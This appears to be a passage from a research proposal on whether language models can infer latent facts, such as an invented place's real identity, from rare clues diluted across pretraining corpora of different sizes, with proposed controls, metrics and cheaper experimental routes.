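Larger models showed a smaller advantage from the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they have a stronger bias towards compression. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model memorises each fact so quickly that it gains less from learning the tree. If that is right, the effect of dilution could vary unpredictably with model size, so a decisive experiment should include at least two sizes.

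### Crossing count with corpus size

Researchers would need to vary the number of fragments and the amount of unrelated text independently to separate the effect of the number of fragments from the effect of their share of the text. The table shows the share and gap for 50-token fragments and 500,000-token batches.

| Fragments per latent | In 1 billion tokens | In 10 billion tokens | In 100 billion tokens |
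|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005%, every 20 steps | 0.00005%, every 200 steps | 0.000005%, every 2,000 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.005%, every 2 steps | 0.0005%, every 20 steps | 0.00005%, every 200 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.05%, 5 per step | 0.005%, every 2 steps | 0.0005%, every 20 steps |

If the number of fragments determines whether the model infers the fact, results should be the same across each row. If their share of the training data determines it, results should match along the diagonals, so that 100 fragments in 1 billion tokens work as well as 1,000 in 10 billion or 10,000 in 100 billion.

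The truth may lie in between, and a single number could describe it. Let N be the number of fragments the model needs to reach half its success rate with concentrated evidence, and let C be the size of the corpus. Then fit

N = *k* × C^α

An α of 0 means only count matters, and an α of 1 means only share matters. Suppose a model needs 1,000 fragments in 1 billion tokens. In 100 billion tokens, it would still need 1,000 if α is 0, but 10,000 if α is 0.5 and 100,000 if α is 1. The last figure is larger than any dose in the table, so if only share matters, every dose might fail in the largest corpus. The experiment would then give a lower limit on α but not its value.

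The grid already reaches the share of the training data we care about. 1,000 fragments in 100 billion tokens make up only twice the share that the 5,045 City 50337 fragments would in a trillion. But the grid can't test 5,045 fragments at that share, and predicting results at a trillion tokens would still mean extrapolating by a factor of ten.

Training every model from scratch would introduce a serious confound. A model trained on only 1 billion tokens has probably learned little about where Paris is, while one trained on 100 billion has learned much more, so adding unrelated text would both dilute the clues and teach the model the geography it needs to use them. A better design would start every run from the same checkpoint, already trained on at least a trillion tokens, and use the three corpora as additional training text. The learning rate should stay constant because lowering it slows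 forgetting.

### Changing the gap on its own

In this grid, the gap always changes along with the share. Take 1,000 fragments in 100 billion tokens, one every 200 steps. Researchers could change the gap in several ways without changing the count or the overall share:

- **Larger batches.** Batches of 5 million tokens would cut the gap to 20 steps. But each fragment would then be a tenth as large a part of its batch, and the run would have a tenth as many steps.
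- **Clumps.** Putting ten fragments in every 2,000th batch would lengthen the gap between appearances tenfold. But a single step could then combine ten clues.
- **A window.** Putting all the fragments in the last tenth of the run would cut the gap to 20 steps. But their share within that window would be ten times higher.

None of these methods isolates the gap perfectly, but their side effects differ. If closer spacing helps and clumping hurts, forgetting is the most likely explanation. Researchers would also have to test every model the same number of training steps after its last fragment. Otherwise, models trained on their last fragment more recently would have an advantage.

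### Places that don't exist

The latent facts should be harmless and new to the model. One practical reason to use invented names, given in *The Future of Facts* (2026), is that it is hard to estimate how often a real fact appears in a modern corpus, even with full access to the data.

Researchers could invent place names such as "Tolvary", using half for real cities, as with City 50337, and half for towns placed at random on a fictional island. In every condition, the corpus would include explicit positions for a few reference towns on the island. A model could identify the real cities by recognising something it already knows, but it would have to construct the island's map.

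An experiment that used only famous cities might overstate what models can infer about unfamiliar subjects. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model tested on 379 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that it hadn't trained on. The model got almost none of the 338 pairs for which it had shown no sign of earlier knowledge, and its successes were concentrated among the other 41.

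The clues would work better as comparisons, such as "Tolvary is closer to Lima than to Cairo", than as distances. Each distance gives about 5.5 bits, so two would usually be enough to pick out one city in 1,000. A comparison gives at most one bit, so the model would need at least ten of them (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10) and would have to combine many documents. Comparisons would also be easier to place in letters, shipping notices and travel diaries, which look more like natural evidence than a list of distances does.

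If a language model writes these documents, it should receive only the clue, not the answer. If it is also told that Tolvary is Lisbon, it may add other hints, such as trams or custard tarts.

*ContinuousBench* (2026) has a useful way to track which facts appear in a corpus. Its corpus describes invented creatures in encyclopedia entries, field notes, accounts of their evolution and side-by-side comparisons. The model that wrote each article also listed the attributes it mentioned, so the researchers could estimate how often each fact appeared. One version of the corpus has 1,408,369 articles, with heavy repetition, and another has 116,739. The articles state their facts outright, but the same kind of list could record every clue to Tolvary. Someone would have to check a sample by hand, because the model might give away the answer in an article without listing it.

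### What the controls rule out

A failure in the diluted runs can't be attributed to dilution if the model is unable to make the inference under any conditions. The first control should therefore train the same checkpoint on the same fragments with no other text. The training method has to match the diluted runs because Wang and colleagues' results with Gemma showed that the method alone can determine whether the model makes the inference.

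The second control replaces the fragments with an equal number of documents that state the fact, such as "Tolvary is an old name for Lisbon", at the same length and spacing. If the model learns the fact from these documents but not from the fragments, it is failing at the inference. If it can't learn the fact even when it is stated, the problem is in learning rare facts of any kind.

*Connecting the Dots* shuffled the names in its test questions, which guards against lucky guesses. A stricter version would also shuffle them in the training data, so that each name appears with clues about many different cities. The text would be almost identical, but there would be nothing consistent to infer. A model that still scored above chance would have to be using a leak or some quirk of the questions.

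The researchers also have to prove that no single fragment reveals the answer. With 1,000 equally likely cities, the best possible guess from one comparison is right 0.2% of the time. They could show a strong model one fragment at a time, with the list of candidates, and check that it is right no more often than that. They could also search the finished corpus for stray uses of the invented names, and keep fragments about the same place out of the same training sequence.

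Karmim and colleagues' experiment suggests one more comparison. In their pretraining data, some people appeared in contexts that combined facts and others never did. The models learned to answer new questions that combined facts, but only about the first group.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, used a similar split in a small artificial world. Every fact appeared alone, but only some also appeared in worked chains of reasoning. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains could improve the model's answers on chains that used facts it had seen only alone. However, their model wrote out each step, while Karmim and colleagues required an immediate answer.

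Both experiments concern stated facts. In the Tolvary experiment, a few places could appear in documents that combine two clues, while the rest appear in documents with only one clue. If the model identifies only the places in the first group, scattered clues aren't enough on their own.

### Deciding what counts as success

A model could learn a lot and still fail to name the hidden city. Besides asking for the name, researchers should ask questions that depend on the city's identity without mentioning it, such as what currency people in Tolvary use. For the island towns, they could ask which of two towns is further north.

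Probabilities would show weaker effects. For each place, the score would be

log P(right answer | its own name) − average log P(same answer | other invented names)

A positive score means the model links the answer to that name in particular. *The Future of Facts* also tests whether a model can confirm a correct statement and reject a false one. A model may be able to do this before it can produce the answer.

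Experiments could also measure how well the model predicts new clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, the models often couldn't name the hidden city, but they predicted its distance from faraway cities they hadn't trained on with an average error of 283 kilometres. If a model trained on diluted evidence can predict that Tolvary is nearer to Madrid than to Oslo but can't name the city, the evidence has had some effect, and the model has failed to turn it into a usable fact.

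Researchers could test whether later training brings out hidden knowledge by briefly training the model on the real names of half the places and then asking about the others, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with characters' preferences. Researchers should also run this test on the model trained on shuffled clues, because practice at naming cities might by itself improve the model's guesses.

### Two hundred places in one run

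Running a separate model for every cell of the grid would be wasteful, since one model can carry many latents. With forty places at each of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 fragments, the totals are:

- 40 × (100 + 300 + 1,000 + 3,000 + 10,000) = 576,000 fragments
- 576,000 × 50 tokens = 28.8 million tokens
- 28.8 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.029% of the corpus

One run per corpus size would then cover all five doses. The researchers should rotate the places between doses in repeated runs, because Paris is easier to identify than Ankara. Most of the compute would go to the largest corpus, which accounts for 90% of the tokens in each set of three runs.

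The drawback is that the format becomes common. In 100 billion tokens, clues about Tolvary might appear every 200 steps, but clues about the 200 places combined would appear almost three times per step. The model would get constant practice at locating invented places, which it would not get for a rare natural latent. A good result could then reflect how often the model saw the task rather than how many clues it saw about any one place.

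To measure whether the shared format helps, a second run could include only the forty places with 100 fragments each, for a total of 4,000 fragments, or one every 50 steps. If the model does much worse on those places than it did in the full run, the format was helping. The researchers could also write the clues for different places in different styles, although some overlap is unavoidable.

Forty places per dose is a fairly small sample. If the model names half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two corpora is about 11 points, so only differences above roughly 22 points would be clear. Testing the same places in both corpora would reduce the uncertainty, but analyzing the real cities and island towns separately would increase it, as would chance differences between training runs.

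### Cheaper routes

The version that needs the least compute would continue training an open checkpoint for a few thousand steps, as Sobotka and colleagues did. This could show whether a mature model combines clues that make up a small share of the training data, and it would be a sensible pilot for the full grid. It can't show what happens to clues that appear before the model has learned much about the subject, or how much of the inference survives a trillion tokens of later text.

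Researchers could instead change the pretraining evidence for real facts. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) chose facts that OLMo 2 models first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and continued to get right. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced documents relevant to those facts, and retrained over the same interval, keeping the other documents in the same order.

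The first experiment used simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. When every document that mentioned both names in a fact was removed, accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31–67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either name stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but required replacing 17–44% of the documents. Moving relevant documents into an earlier interval made the model learn more of the facts early. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments.

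The accuracy that remained could come from direct statements of the facts rather than inference from indirect evidence. The models had also trained on earlier documents, which the researchers left alone, and some of those probably stated the facts. Nadkarni and colleagues mention chains of facts across documents as another possible explanation, and note that matching documents one at a time could miss such connections.

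The method also works for more complex knowledge. For a set of science questions, researchers used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents per question and replaced them. Accuracy for the 1-billion-weight model fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, against a baseline of 25%. When they chose the documents with a search based on meaning instead, accuracy fell only to 59.4%. So a standard search tool may miss much of the relevant evidence.

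One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether models learn from implicit evidence. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the models became less inclined to assume, for instance, that a developer was a man. A model can learn that stereotype from the overall pattern even if no document states it. But professions and pronouns are very common in web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can learn from rare clues.

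To adapt the method to inference, researchers would remove every document that states a fact, keep those that only imply it, and compare the resulting model with one trained without either kind. They would have to do this from the start of pretraining, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues changed the data only in intervals of 150 or 500 steps, all early in training. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that identical reruns gave different results, with standard deviations of up to about 5 points on the question sets, so detecting a small effect would require many repeats.

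Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to find indirect evidence for grammar, avoid most of this retraining. Researchers could use them to look for documents that may have contributed to an inference in an existing model. But Nadkarni and colleagues report that other researchers have found these methods sometimes do no better than keyword search and can give high scores to documents that don't contain the information.

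Scattered fragments would be especially hard to find this way. If a trillion-token corpus contains a billion documents and 5,045 of them are fragments, a method that wrongly flags 0.01% of the other documents would produce 100,000 false leads, about twenty for every fragment. Influence functions may also miss an effect that depends on many clues together, because they score documents one at a time. The planted places would test the method well, because the researchers would know which documents should score highly.

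### Which results would support which view

All but the last three rows of the table apply to a model that succeeds when the fragments are concentrated, learns the stated version of the fact at the same count, and scores at chance after training on shuffled clues.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The same number of fragments works in 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens | Inference survives dilution, at least over this range, and count governs |
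| Ten times as much text requires about ten times as many fragments | Dilution defeats inference for latents with a fixed number of clues, and share governs |
| Success falls as the corpus grows, but recovers when the fragments are closer together | Dilution defeats inference mainly through forgetting |
| The diluted model fails at first, but succeeds after brief practice on other places, and the shuffled model doesn't | Pretraining combines the clues, and later training brings out the result |
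| The model identifies renamed cities but can't place towns on the fictional island | Diluted evidence is enough for recognising a familiar concept, but not for constructing a new one |
| The model predicts new clues well but can't name or use the place, even after practice | Pretraining teaches a narrow pattern, with no general inference |
| Places with few fragments succeed in the full run but fail when the other places are absent | The shared format was helping, so the result doesn't carry over to an isolated latent |
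| The model fails even when documents state the fact | The model learns too little from rare documents of any kind, so the run says little about inference |
| The model fails with concentrated fragments | None of the three views, because this model can't make the inference at all |
| The model trained on shuffled clues also succeeds | None of the three views, because the answer leaked or the test is faulty |
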